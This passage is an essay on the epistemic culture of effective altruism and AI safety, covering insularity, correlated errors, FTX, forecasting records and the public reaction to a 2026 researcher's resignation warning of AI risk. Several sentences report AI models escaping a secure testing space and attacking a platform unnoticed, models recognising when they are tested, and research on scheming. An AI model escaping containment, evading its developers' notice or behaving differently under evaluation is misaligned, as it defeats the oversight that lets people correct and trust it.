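To study close groups, a researcher could list every shared house and small organisation that rationalists started in the Bay Area between, say, 2010 and 2018, find a similar number started by musicians, activists and software founders, and interview former members of all of them. The researcher would have to make the list before learning which groups had serious problems. Most of the interviews would probably be about ordinary matters such as household chores.

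## What community norms do to the quality of the work

People who share a house can treat one another kindly and still produce bad research. They may agree so readily about AI that nobody notices a weak argument, and they may enjoy living together more because they agree. This would matter less in a field with quick feedback. A charity that hands out bed nets can count malaria deaths, but a researcher trying to prevent a catastrophe in 2040 may wait years to learn whether she was right. Until then, she depends on colleagues to point out her mistakes.

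### The objection to value alignment

Three years before she wrote about the PELTIV draft, Cremer argued that effective altruists agree with one another too much. In her 2020 essay *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, she accepted that agreement is efficient, because colleagues who share goals, methods and even eating habits waste little time arguing. An organisation that wants the most from every pound will therefore prefer to hire them.

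She complained that these recruits later choose other recruits and grantees who resemble them, while people who don't fit leave or never join. Eventually, she argued, nobody in the group finds the alternative to a shared assumption plausible enough to investigate. She thought the movement was confusing efficiency with effectiveness, since a team can quickly finish work that turns out to be the wrong work.

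She searched the movement's documents for a definition of "value-aligned" and didn't find one. The term might mean wanting to do the most good, supporting the movement, or sharing a whole worldview. Applicants can't prove that they meet a standard nobody has written down, so a lot depends on whether the interviewer feels that they "get it".

Cremer also thought that admiration for intelligence made disagreement risky. If a junior member finds a leader's decision puzzling, either the leader is wrong or she has misunderstood, and in a group that prizes quick minds she may not want to find out which in public. Small technical objections are safe and even win respect, but an objection to a basic assumption can make her look slow or like an outsider. Cremer named twelve men whom members revered for their intellect, and no women.

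Her best numbers came from surveys of ethical views.

| Ethical view | Philosophers | Effective altruists, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism: results decide what is right | 23% | 81% |
| Deontology: some duties hold whatever the results | 25% | 3% |
| Virtue ethics: good character comes first | 18% | 7% |

The gap is very large, but as one of her readers pointed out, a movement for getting the best results will attract people who judge actions by results. So the figures can't show that membership changed anyone's mind, though they do suggest which objections people in a meeting are likely to miss. If four in five of them reason from consequences, few will ask whether a plan breaks a promise.

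Another reader, who knew AI safety well, replied that the part of the movement concerned with the long-term future was only an interest group. The reader argued that it should be far more diverse if it were going to settle humanity's future alone, but that a lobby can put efficiency first. This is a good reply where other lobbies are arguing back, but it was weaker in AI safety, where hardly anybody else worked on the problem for about a decade.

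A third reader thought deference was most common among people on the edge of the movement, and that researchers were more sceptical. If so, deference is less of a worry for the research but still a worry for recruitment, because our nineteen-year-old would hear more certainty at the campus talk than the researchers feel.

Cremer said she was reporting her own impressions and couldn't tell how common the pattern was. She also agreed that other fields have hierarchies and heroes, but thought these did more harm in effective altruism because its members hope to act on behalf of everybody.

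### A hundred people, three opinions

Shared mistakes matter so much because averaging people's estimates doesn't remove them. Suppose 100 people each estimate the chance that a research programme will work. If their errors are unrelated, the guesses that are too high and too low largely cancel out in the average. If they have all read the same blogs, their errors will tend to lean the same way, and the part they share will remain in the average.

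Let each person's error have variance σ², which is the average squared size of the error if people are right on average. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n people has n individual variances and n(n − 1) paired terms, so its variance is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m fully independent people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

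m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

which is the number of independent opinions that the group is really worth.

| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between members' errors is r, the group is never worth more than 1/r independent opinions, however large it gets. At a correlation of 0.3, adding 900 like-minded people to the first hundred adds less than a tenth of an opinion. Adding one outsider who is as accurate as any one member, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, raises the total from 3.3 to 4.3.

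She does so only if the group gives her view almost a quarter of the weight. If it counts her as one vote in 101, the total stays at about 3.3, so inviting a critic to the meeting and then taking a vote achieves very little.

An outsider's opinion adds less if she knows less about the subject. If her typical error is three times as large as an insider's, she adds only a ninth of an opinion, which is still more than the 900 would add. An outsider who got her views from the same blogs as the insiders may add nothing.

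Nobody has measured r among effective altruists, so a hundred of them might be worth seventeen independent opinions or only three. Their level of agreement can't settle this, because r concerns shared errors and people also agree when they are right, as chemists do about the boiling point of water. But deference almost certainly raises r. If Tom believes that human-level AI will arrive by 2035 because Anna told him so, a newcomer who talks to both will think she has heard two independent opinions. One of Cremer's readers suggested a simple remedy: anybody who reports what a respected person believes should also report the reason, so that the newcomer could notice that Tom's reason is the same as Anna's.

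### The price of speaking

Disagreement can't correct anything if people keep it to themselves. Early in 2023 about ten effective altruists published an anonymous critique of the movement of more than 20,000 words. Most of them worked on extinction risk. They had reached many of the same conclusions separately, and each had worried alone until they learned in private conversations that others agreed.

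They thought the movement put too much effort into curing individuals of bias. They took research on groups to show that a group's judgement depends less on its members' individual biases than on who belongs to it, how it shares power and what it lets people say. They also thought that "value-aligned" had come to mean accepting a package of beliefs, including utilitarianism, longtermism and a preference for technical solutions, even though a person could want to do the most good and reject nearly all of it.

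The critics distinguished shallow criticism, which proposes a technical adjustment in the movement's own vocabulary, from deep criticism, which suggests that something fundamental is wrong or that a powerful person is mistaken. They loved how warmly effective altruists received shallow criticism. Some members said they had learned to disguise deep criticisms as naive questions.

The critics were cautious mainly because of money. They believed prominent funders who said that applicants should feel free to criticise, but they still thought it rational to keep quiet. An example suggests they were right. Suppose a researcher lives on a grant of £60,000 a year and sees a 5% chance that a blunt essay will lose her the next one. Her expected loss is £3,000, while any benefit from the essay goes mostly to other people. She may well say nothing, even though the funder would very probably have kept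 its word.

More reassurance from the funder would help an applicant only a little. Having several other places to apply would make her much safer, but one funder supplied about three quarters of the listed money in AI safety in 2025.

Because the critique is anonymous, no one can check whether its writers lost grants for their opinions. It describes people facing "soft" censorship from superiors after criticising prominent figures, but names none of them. Silence is also hard to interpret, because frightened people and contented people both keep quiet. The critique itself appeared on the movement's main forum, which is some evidence against censorship. Its best evidence is a specific warning that effective altruists had ignored.

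### FTX as a test

Effective altruists held a contest for criticism of their own movement. One entrant warned that taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried carried political and ethical risks, and that effective altruists had a blind spot about conflicts of interest. The entrant used a pseudonym, fearing for their career, and won nothing. Someone else posted a comment giving several reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, but eventually deleted it after readers voted it down heavily. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

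Some people near the top of the movement knew Bankman-Fried well and had mentored him. A critic on the forum later argued that they could have noticed at least two danger signs. There were reports of his bad behaviour in the early days of Alameda, his trading firm, and nobody had set aside the money promised to the Future Fund, FTX's grant-making arm. Neither sign would have shown them that he was committing fraud, and many unpleasant employers handle their customers' money honestly.

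Cremer wrote in Vox that at a Halloween gathering less than two weeks before FTX went bankrupt, an effective altruist joked that the best costume would be a crypto crash, and everybody laughed. She found it ironic that people who devoted themselves to unlikely disasters had done so little to check their own benefactor. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund itself. He therefore doubted that such people could predict threats to humanity, which are more complex and much further away.

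Defenders answered that professional investors, including Sequoia Capital, SoftBank and the Singaporean state investor Temasek, had missed the fraud too, despite having a great deal at stake and far more financial expertise than a charity. They argued that it would have been odd for someone with an AI-safety grant to assume that they understood FTX's accounts better than Sequoia did. The critic replied that investors had been rushing to close deals in a hot market, whereas Bankman-Fried's mentors had known him for years and were in no rush.

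The defenders are right about detecting the fraud, and their point also weakens the argument that value alignment was to blame, since the investors weren't effective altruists and were fooled anyway. Cowen's inference is also weak, because a person may understand viruses and still be a poor judge of a friend.

But the comparison with investors leaves out how much each side depended on FTX. A large investment fund can lose one stake completely and carry on. Suppose a charity gets 60% of its income from one young cryptocurrency exchange, and such exchanges have a one-in-ten chance of failing in any year. Even without inside knowledge, its director can ask for the money in advance, keep a reserve and avoid hiring people with money that has only been promised. Many effective altruists had not prepared for FTX to fail, even though they claim to be good at preparing for unlikely disasters.

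### Who counts as an expert

Outsiders can correct a group only if its members regard them as worth listening to. Taillandier and colleagues examined how effective altruists decide whom to listen to, using interviews from three studies: 55 on neglected tropical diseases, 76 on meat grown from animal cells, and 46 on effective altruism, extinction risk and transhumanism. They then added 5, 20 and 15 more, respectively, for a total of 217.

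Effective altruists changed what counted as expertise in all three fields. Health campaigners had coined the label "neglected" for tropical diseases that lacked the attention given to malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. An effective altruist with a degree in philosophy, politics and economics applied the label to those diseases too, because they were also underfunded. Scientists working on cultured meat welcomed the money but complained of dogmatism and of people with no training who justified grants with a "little, tiny equation".

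The movement went furthest in AI safety. Karnofsky had concluded that no existing field held the relevant expertise, so his organisation set out to create one, and gave more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus between 2016 and 2023. It had made AI a priority after what it called a "shallow investigation", which consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public. People who are already alarmed are likely to share the same errors, and consulting only them makes those errors harder to detect.

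But the academic experts had their own pressures. A computer science professor told the interviewers that he might spend more time on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and couldn't support as many students. So a poll of university departments at the time would have had some correlated errors in the other direction.

The interviews also show disagreement within the movement. Members doubted their own metrics, and one said expected values for the distant future were "kind of like magic numbers". A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the leaders' interest in extinction risk had put them out of touch with ordinary members. Taillandier and colleagues concluded that priorities changed through real struggles between people who wanted different things. However, most of the AI interviews date from 2016 to 2021, before so much of the movement's money and attention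 went to AI.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, gives a more worrying account, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student reads a book with a campus group, takes careers advice from the same network, publishes on its forums and competes for its prizes. By the time anyone asks her for an expert opinion on AI, she has learned most of what she knows about the subject through the community.

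That is a fair description of the way many people enter the field, but it would also fit much of physics, where researchers train their own students, edit their own journals and award their own prizes. The First Monday study deliberately leaves out other communities, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Physics does have experiments that can show a whole department is wrong, while a forecast about 2040 is harder to test.

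The boundary also affects which harms count. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers the obvious definition of AI safety as research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Many people in the field would probably accept this definition, yet they often speak and act as if the field were narrower. Someone studying biased medical software might fit the definition but never be invited into the community.

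### Speed and scrutiny

Safety researchers often skip academic peer review, partly because it is slow. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Reviewers in computer science are also overworked and unpaid, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing. A researcher who expects dangerous AI within two years has little patience for this process.

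David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected other reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing papers. Some didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, and some were too busy. Others said that all the people they wanted to talk to were already working with them. This last reason is a clear example of Cremer's worry, since the people who might find a mistake in the work are presumably not among those the researchers want to talk to.

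The harm is already visible in interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. Researchers who study language processing complained to one another that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods. This wastes time, but someone who knows the older papers can spot it.

A misread result is harder to catch. Transformer also reports that critics have compared research on "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own aims, to the experiments of fifty years ago in which enthusiasts tried to teach language to apes. The critics took the risk seriously, but they worried that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected rogue AI would be inclined to see it. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so money from within the movement paid for a rather unflattering account of it.

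### Compared with another field

Very little of this evidence compares AI safety with anything else. The exception is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which compares AI safety with AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination. They gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and calculated how often researchers with at least two papers collaborated with others in their own field.

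| Share of links that stay within the field | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Between researchers | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| Between researchers, without the 100 best connected | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| Between researchers, without the 400 best connected | 83.5% | 82.2% |
| Between papers that share an author | 46.5% | 61.6% |

AI safety looks slightly more closed than ethics in the first row, but the difference reverses once the hundred best-connected people are removed, and ethics is clearly more closed in the last row. Both fields are insular, and the figures give no good reason to single out safety. A few people connect the two fields, and 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between them.

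However, the study covers only conference papers and leaves out preprints and forum posts. It is therefore least able to measure the most closed part of AI safety, because a researcher who talks only to colleagues and publishes only on LessWrong wouldn't appear in it.

Mainstream computer science may not be an impartial standard either. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, the editors of the *First Monday* special issue, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in computer science publications. If they are right, an AI-safety researcher who moves from a charity to a university department would still be subject to rich people's preferences, though different ones.

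Effective altruists have argued among themselves about how their work compares with academic work. An engineer who had studied or taught at five universities praised the movement for admitting mistakes, attaching probabilities to claims and including reasons against its own funding proposals. A sceptic replied that the movement easily beat Reddit on this but should be compared with academia. The engineer granted that academics are much more rigorous about citing their sources. Effective altruists seem better at saying how sure they are and academics at showing where a claim came from, both of which a reader needs to check the claim.

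### The forecasting record

The best answer to the charge of bad judgement is that these communities took AI seriously long before most experts did. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed worries about it as very fringe. If like-minded people had only been repeating one another's mistakes, events would probably have proved them wrong by now.

So far, people who expected AI to develop slowly have mostly been wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics, were among those who underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and only slightly. When they promised something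 in six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

Todd has a stake in the answer because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which has long urged people to work on AI. But he also faulted his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. Yet his forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 proved too cautious.

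Forecasters did better in an earlier check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecast from a survey with results at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So some forecasters predicted the next year's results on particular tests fairly well, and their large errors were underestimates, as Todd describes.

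Neither exercise separates effective altruists from other forecasters, and readers of LessWrong may be among the experts, the company staff and even the superforecasters. The results support a belief that is common in these communities, that AI would improve very fast, but they don't show that the communities' habits produced it. When a closed group is right about one big thing, its members may have reasoned well or been lucky together, and the formula for correlated errors can't be used to tell which. Checking the group's views on more subjects would help. One effective altruist has asked for the same kind of audit of the movement's views on cryptocurrency, where its record is probably worse, and on prediction markets and land taxes, because people say "EAs predicted it" as though it were a single qualification.

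Forecasting how fast AI will advance is also different from forecasting how dangerous it will be. Someone can be right that AI will soon do most office work and wrong that it will then try to seize power. FrontierMath results can be checked against known answers, but a claim about extinction can't be checked in time to be useful.

*Effective altruism has very good epistemics*, an essay on the EA Forum, defends the movement's habits of reasoning more broadly. The writer, a blogger, used to wonder whether anyone had properly vetted the movement's main ideas, but became steadily more impressed by its leaders after joining Forethought, a research organisation within the movement. He has seen more of their reasoning than an outsider can, but people who join an organisation usually think better of it than people who leave. Cremer's evidence has the opposite bias, because disillusioned members sought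 her out.

A commenter replied that effective altruists have a particular vice of putting invented numbers into a simple model and presenting the alarming result as a forecast. The commenter cited *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, which 80,000 Hours made into a video and called "research-based". Others answered that a rough number is better than none, and that authors usually add a dozen caveats, which readers ignore. They also gave *AI 2027*'s forecasters credit for publicly pushing their date back to 2029.

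Both sides have a point, but a caveat works only if it reaches the audience. Two of the scenario's main forecasters later gave ranges for the arrival of superintelligence that spanned more than a hundred years. A viewer who remembers only the year in the title will come away with a very different idea of the timing from what the forecasters believe.

### Too much criticism, or too little

Effective altruists publish a lot of criticism of their own movement, which counts against the claim that they suppress it. Groups in the movement have twice offered five-figure prizes for the best criticism of their work, and the EA Forum has separate tags for criticism of effective altruism and of its culture. Corrections sometimes change where money goes. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate of how much good deworming does after learning of serious errors in the figures it had relied on, and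 GiveWell eventually dropped a leading deworming charity from its top recommendations.

Some members think there is far too much criticism. One long-standing effective altruist complained that the only truly safe position in the movement is to be a gadfly who criticises other people's projects and runs none. Answering critics takes time and hurts, and it feels like important work even when it isn't. Critics get to look virtuous straight away, while nobody records the grants that discouraged people never applied for. When a philosopher circulated a draft answering the movement's opponents, some readers accused him of bad faith for criticising the critics.

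Other members defended the persistent critics. They argued that scientists have peer review, journalists have fact-checkers and Wikipedia has a rule about sources, but a claim on the EA Forum goes unchecked unless a reader looks for mistakes. Another person pointed out that a forum is bound to contain more criticism than action because it is a place for talking, and work such as distributing bed nets happens elsewhere.

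These complaints can be reconciled. One reply argued that effective altruists had been far too trusting of their leaders and far too hard on ordinary members who were trying to do a good job. Its author had once applied to the FTX Future Fund. While FTX was committing an enormous fraud, the fund's staff raised concerns about extremely unlikely ways the applicant's project might do harm.

Differences in what critics risk explain much of this. A volunteer who posts a plan for a small project may have a dozen objections by the evening, from people who risk nothing by making them. A researcher who says her main funder has the wrong priorities risks her income. The movement can therefore have too much criticism of small projects and too little of major funders. Asking everybody to be kinder or braver would change the total amount of criticism but not this imbalance.

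Funders could do more by reducing the penalty for speaking openly where it is greatest. A five-year grant that the funder can't withdraw would let a researcher say what she thinks for at least the first four years. It would be better still if several funders pooled money for critics, because no single funder could then choose its own critics.

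## Whether outsiders should discount the warnings

Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone have only a stranger's word for it, whereas researchers who share an office can ask one another for reasons. In September 2026, a very large number of these people heard the warning from the same person.

### Seven posts

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his announcement had more than 115 million views a day later. By the weekend it had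 169 million. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) calculates that this was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, in a reply quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A company would normally respond with a statement about how seriously it takes safety. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what people want. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building AI.

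A summary and a translation both changed the dates in the warnings. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's 10% covers the ten years to 2036. paddo's summary applied Hubinger's figure to "this decade". Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of Duncan's essay on the rationalists, puts Coxon's date at the end of the century, about seventy years later than he wrote.

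His complaint was also narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. But Stanciuc points out that he didn't call either company's safety work fake. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that people under pressure to race have to cut corners eventually.

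Few of Coxon's colleagues seem to have been surprised. According to a New York Times report summarised in Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), one employee wrote in Anthropic's internal chat that everyone there had been saying this and the only difference was that it was now public. In July, more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to help "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had given much the same warning before, and that many earlier alarms hadn't caught on.

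### "Psy-op" and "playbook"

More than twenty members of Congress called for action. Elon Musk, who is building his own frontier AI company, called the affair a "psy-op". A week after the resignation, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) gave the most detailed version of this suspicion. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, had taken the story more or less at face value until his son looked into it.

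Goertzel alleges that Coxon was an effective altruist before he was an AI researcher. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two of the movement's funds. One campaign group reads the filings as showing that in 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme for work on the long-term future, which Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation funded. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip". He concludes that Coxon was a committed believer who joined the companies to change them from within, as 80,000 Hours has long advised people to do, and then timed his departure.

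The scholarship would be a real connection if the record is right, but the fellowship is a weak one, since students rarely know who funds their college. In the Axios interview, Coxon talked about his shares, the race between companies and the behaviour of the models, and effective altruism didn't come up. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fears are sincere and finds the advice to work inside the companies quite reasonable. He objects to the public's impression that Coxon is an ordinary programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became frightened.

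Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public-relations firm with many AI-safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any third party. Anyone with 100 million views would need help with media requests, so hiring a firm afterwards would prove little. But one source also said the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent AI-safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If that is true, somebody knew about the announcement beforehand. And if Coxon's denial was false, people have a reason to trust him less on other matters.

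Even if there was a playbook, it had mostly failed until then. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon "stumbled into" the reaction with no idea of what would follow. Lambert argues that people had been trying to raise the alarm for years with little effect, and that events in 2026 made others more receptive. OpenAI's models had recently coordinated an escape from a secure testing space and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, without their developers noticing. This seems to explain the reaction's reach better than a press agent does, though a press agent may have helped.

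Officials had been making this kind of argument for longer. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused an Anthropic co-founder of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, meaning that a company frightens the government into writing rules that its competitors can't afford to follow (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). A month later, Sacks said a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). After Coxon's posts, the Department of War declared its support for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small party that claims to know the future and to have a right to make everybody else comply (Sankar, 2026,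 *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*).

### What a warning is worth

If people believe a warning because they trust the person who gives it, that person's membership of a close community matters a great deal. It hardly matters if they believe the warning because they have checked the reasons for it.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous. An independent expert who studied the system would warn 60% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. In 1,000 cases, 100 systems are dangerous and 900 are safe, so the expert gives 60 correct warnings and 90 false ones. A warning therefore raises the chance of danger to 60 in 150, or 40%.

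Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a committed believer warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 70% of the safe ones. The believer gives 90 correct warnings and 630 false ones, so a warning raises the chance that a system is dangerous only from 10% to 12.5%. The same arithmetic works for other hypothetical speakers.

| What the outsider hears | How often, if the danger is real | How often, if it isn't | Chance of danger afterwards |
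|---|---|---|---|
| An independent expert warns | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| A committed believer warns | 90% | 70% | 12.5% |
| A committed sceptic warns | 30% | 2% | 62.5% |
| A committed believer says it is safe | 10% | 30% | 3.6% |
| An investor in AI says it is safe | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |

So discounting the warnings is reasonable, and the discount can be large. But a believer's warning should still raise an outsider's estimate of the danger, if only slightly. Someone who concludes that AI is safer than they had thought because the warning came from a strange sect in Berkeley has made a mistake, unless they think the sect is less likely to warn when the danger is real. The last row applies to Musk, Goertzel and Sankar, who all have money or a life's work in AI, so their dismissals warrant a discount too.

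A believer's opinion is most informative when other believers would not welcome it. If Yudkowsky announced tomorrow that he had stopped worrying, that would tell us more than the same announcement from a professor with no known views. Similarly, a sceptic who changes their mind is more persuasive than an independent expert, although a reader should check how the sceptic was found. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist, told a reporter that he had at first found the movement's shift to AI off-putting and had been "totally wrong about it". But he was attending EA Global, and people who stayed unconvinced had less reason to be there.

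Agreement among many believers is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. Ten who had done so would raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to 58%, while ten who had all learned their views from the same essays would leave it not far above 12.5%, the estimate after hearing from one believer. The 1,100 signatures on the July petition fall somewhere between these two cases, and nobody knows where. Many of the signatories have presumably read the same websites, but their warning deserves some extra weight because they were asking the government to slow down the industry that pays them.

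Nobody has measured how often real believers warn about safe systems, so an outsider has to guess which row Coxon belongs in. Goertzel's history of him, if accurate, makes the second row more likely. It doesn't make it certain, because someone who arrived worried might have stopped worrying during three years inside the companies.

### Shares, tests and escapes

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he kept none of them. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. This is good evidence against the theory that he was advertising Anthropic's products by making them sound powerful. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI in the same posts. Goertzel would add that Coxon now hopes to do public work on what the next few years of AI will bring, and that fame would help him do it.

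He almost certainly means it, but none of this bears on whether he is right. People, including members of a 1950s group that waited for a flying saucer, have given up far more than unvested shares for beliefs that turned out to be false.

Some of his claims require more trust in him than others. He reported that people building AI fear it could kill everyone. He was well placed to know, and Hubinger, the internal chat and the chief executive have since backed this up, so there is little reason left to discount it. He also told Axios that models now know when someone is testing them and think about it, and that this is "just a daily fact" of the work. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same task twice, presented once as a test and once as ordinary work, and comparing what it does. The result doesn't depend on whether the researcher belongs to the community.

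No one has special knowledge of how likely AI is to kill everyone, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that readers can't replicate like an experiment. His admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence deserves much more weight, because it describes his own department and embarrasses his employer. He would also be among the first to know if it were untrue.

Outsiders are limited in what they can check because the companies own the most capable models and the records of what those models did. An outsider who wants to examine the Hugging Face attack, for example, needs permission from OpenAI or has to rely on its account. Until that changes, outsiders have to take even the experimental evidence partly on the companies' word.

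### Doubt within the model

Rao makes a deeper criticism than the charge of orchestration. He thinks people shaped by these ideas are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty but bad at doubting the framework that produces the numbers. A forecaster may cut her estimate from 80% to 60% and feel suitably humble without ever asking whether she has valued the right things, whose evidence she has left out, or who entitled her to set priorities for everybody else. Honest people can have this fault, and Rao grants that his friends in the movement have at least as much integrity as he does.

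Suppose a researcher's model puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, with a range of 10% to 30%. When pressed, she also says there is an even chance that the whole model is misconceived, in which case the true figure would be nearer 1%. Her overall estimate should then be 10.5%, near the bottom of her range, because the range reflected only her uncertainty about the model's inputs and not the chance that the model itself was wrong.

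But a misconceived model can understate the risk as well as overstate it. If the better model gives 40%, her overall estimate should be 30%. Rao's argument is a reason to be less certain of any such estimate, and a politician who finds it reassuring has assumed that the true risk is lower.

Effective altruists can also reply that they have thought hard about being wrong on fundamentals. MacAskill and Ord wrote a book with another philosopher about how to act when one doesn't know which moral theory is true. Its main proposal is to give each theory a probability and weigh them up, which Rao would presumably call an example of what he is criticizing. He thinks the method should have less authority when things won't fit on a single scale, whereas effective altruists treat the misfit as a problem to be solved by better analysis.

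He seems right about this, and it matters most for how the movement ranks causes. Putting extinction above malaria because trillions of people might live in the future depends on a good deal of philosophy. People would object to being killed by 2036 whatever they thought of that philosophy, so a reader can reject longtermism and still want to know whether these systems are likely to escape control. Rao's complaint that the movement relies too little on observation also applies to its answers to that question, but the remedy there is more observation.

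### Ties to Anthropic

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead.

Anthropic has close ties to effective altruism. Amodei was among the first fifty people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and once shared a group house with Karnofsky. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who now works for the company. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has served on a trust that in theory has significant control over Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its stock market flotation to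 bring the movement billions of dollars.

Suppose a charity expects £10 million in gifts from Anthropic's shareholders, and a government ban on more powerful models would halve the share price. Supporting the ban could cost the charity £5 million. Its director may be honest and still find the arguments for a ban a little weaker than she otherwise would.

This bias is the opposite of the one Sacks alleges. He thinks the connection with Anthropic makes people exaggerate the danger, and Crozier (2026) makes a similar argument in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Williams thinks the connection makes them too timid to stop it. Both could be right, because a company might gain from strict rules that burden its smaller competitors but lose heavily from a ban, which would give its friends reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to oppose a ban. If Williams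 is right, outsiders should be most suspicious when somebody in the movement assures them that a careful company can be trusted to go first.

A fair test of a group's independence is therefore its position on measures that would hurt Anthropic, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to bar AI that exceeds human capabilities. Some of the movement's members do well on this test. Effective altruists have accused Anthropic, in long public posts, of quietly retreating from its safety promises, and Coxon attacked the company by name. But Hubinger agreed with nearly everything Coxon wrote and stayed in his job. Stanciuc sees a trap in which everybody thinks the risk is real but nobody will stop, because stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. That reasoning may be sound, but an outsider has no way to tell whether people accept it for that reason or because they have a salary to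 lose.

The other half of Williams's complaint is about values. Goertzel says longtermists count the welfare of future machines alongside that of future people. If so, they might object less than most voters would to machines inheriting the Earth. This hardly describes the people giving the warnings, who evidently object strongly, but counting machine welfare might affect what some of them would accept in a compromise.

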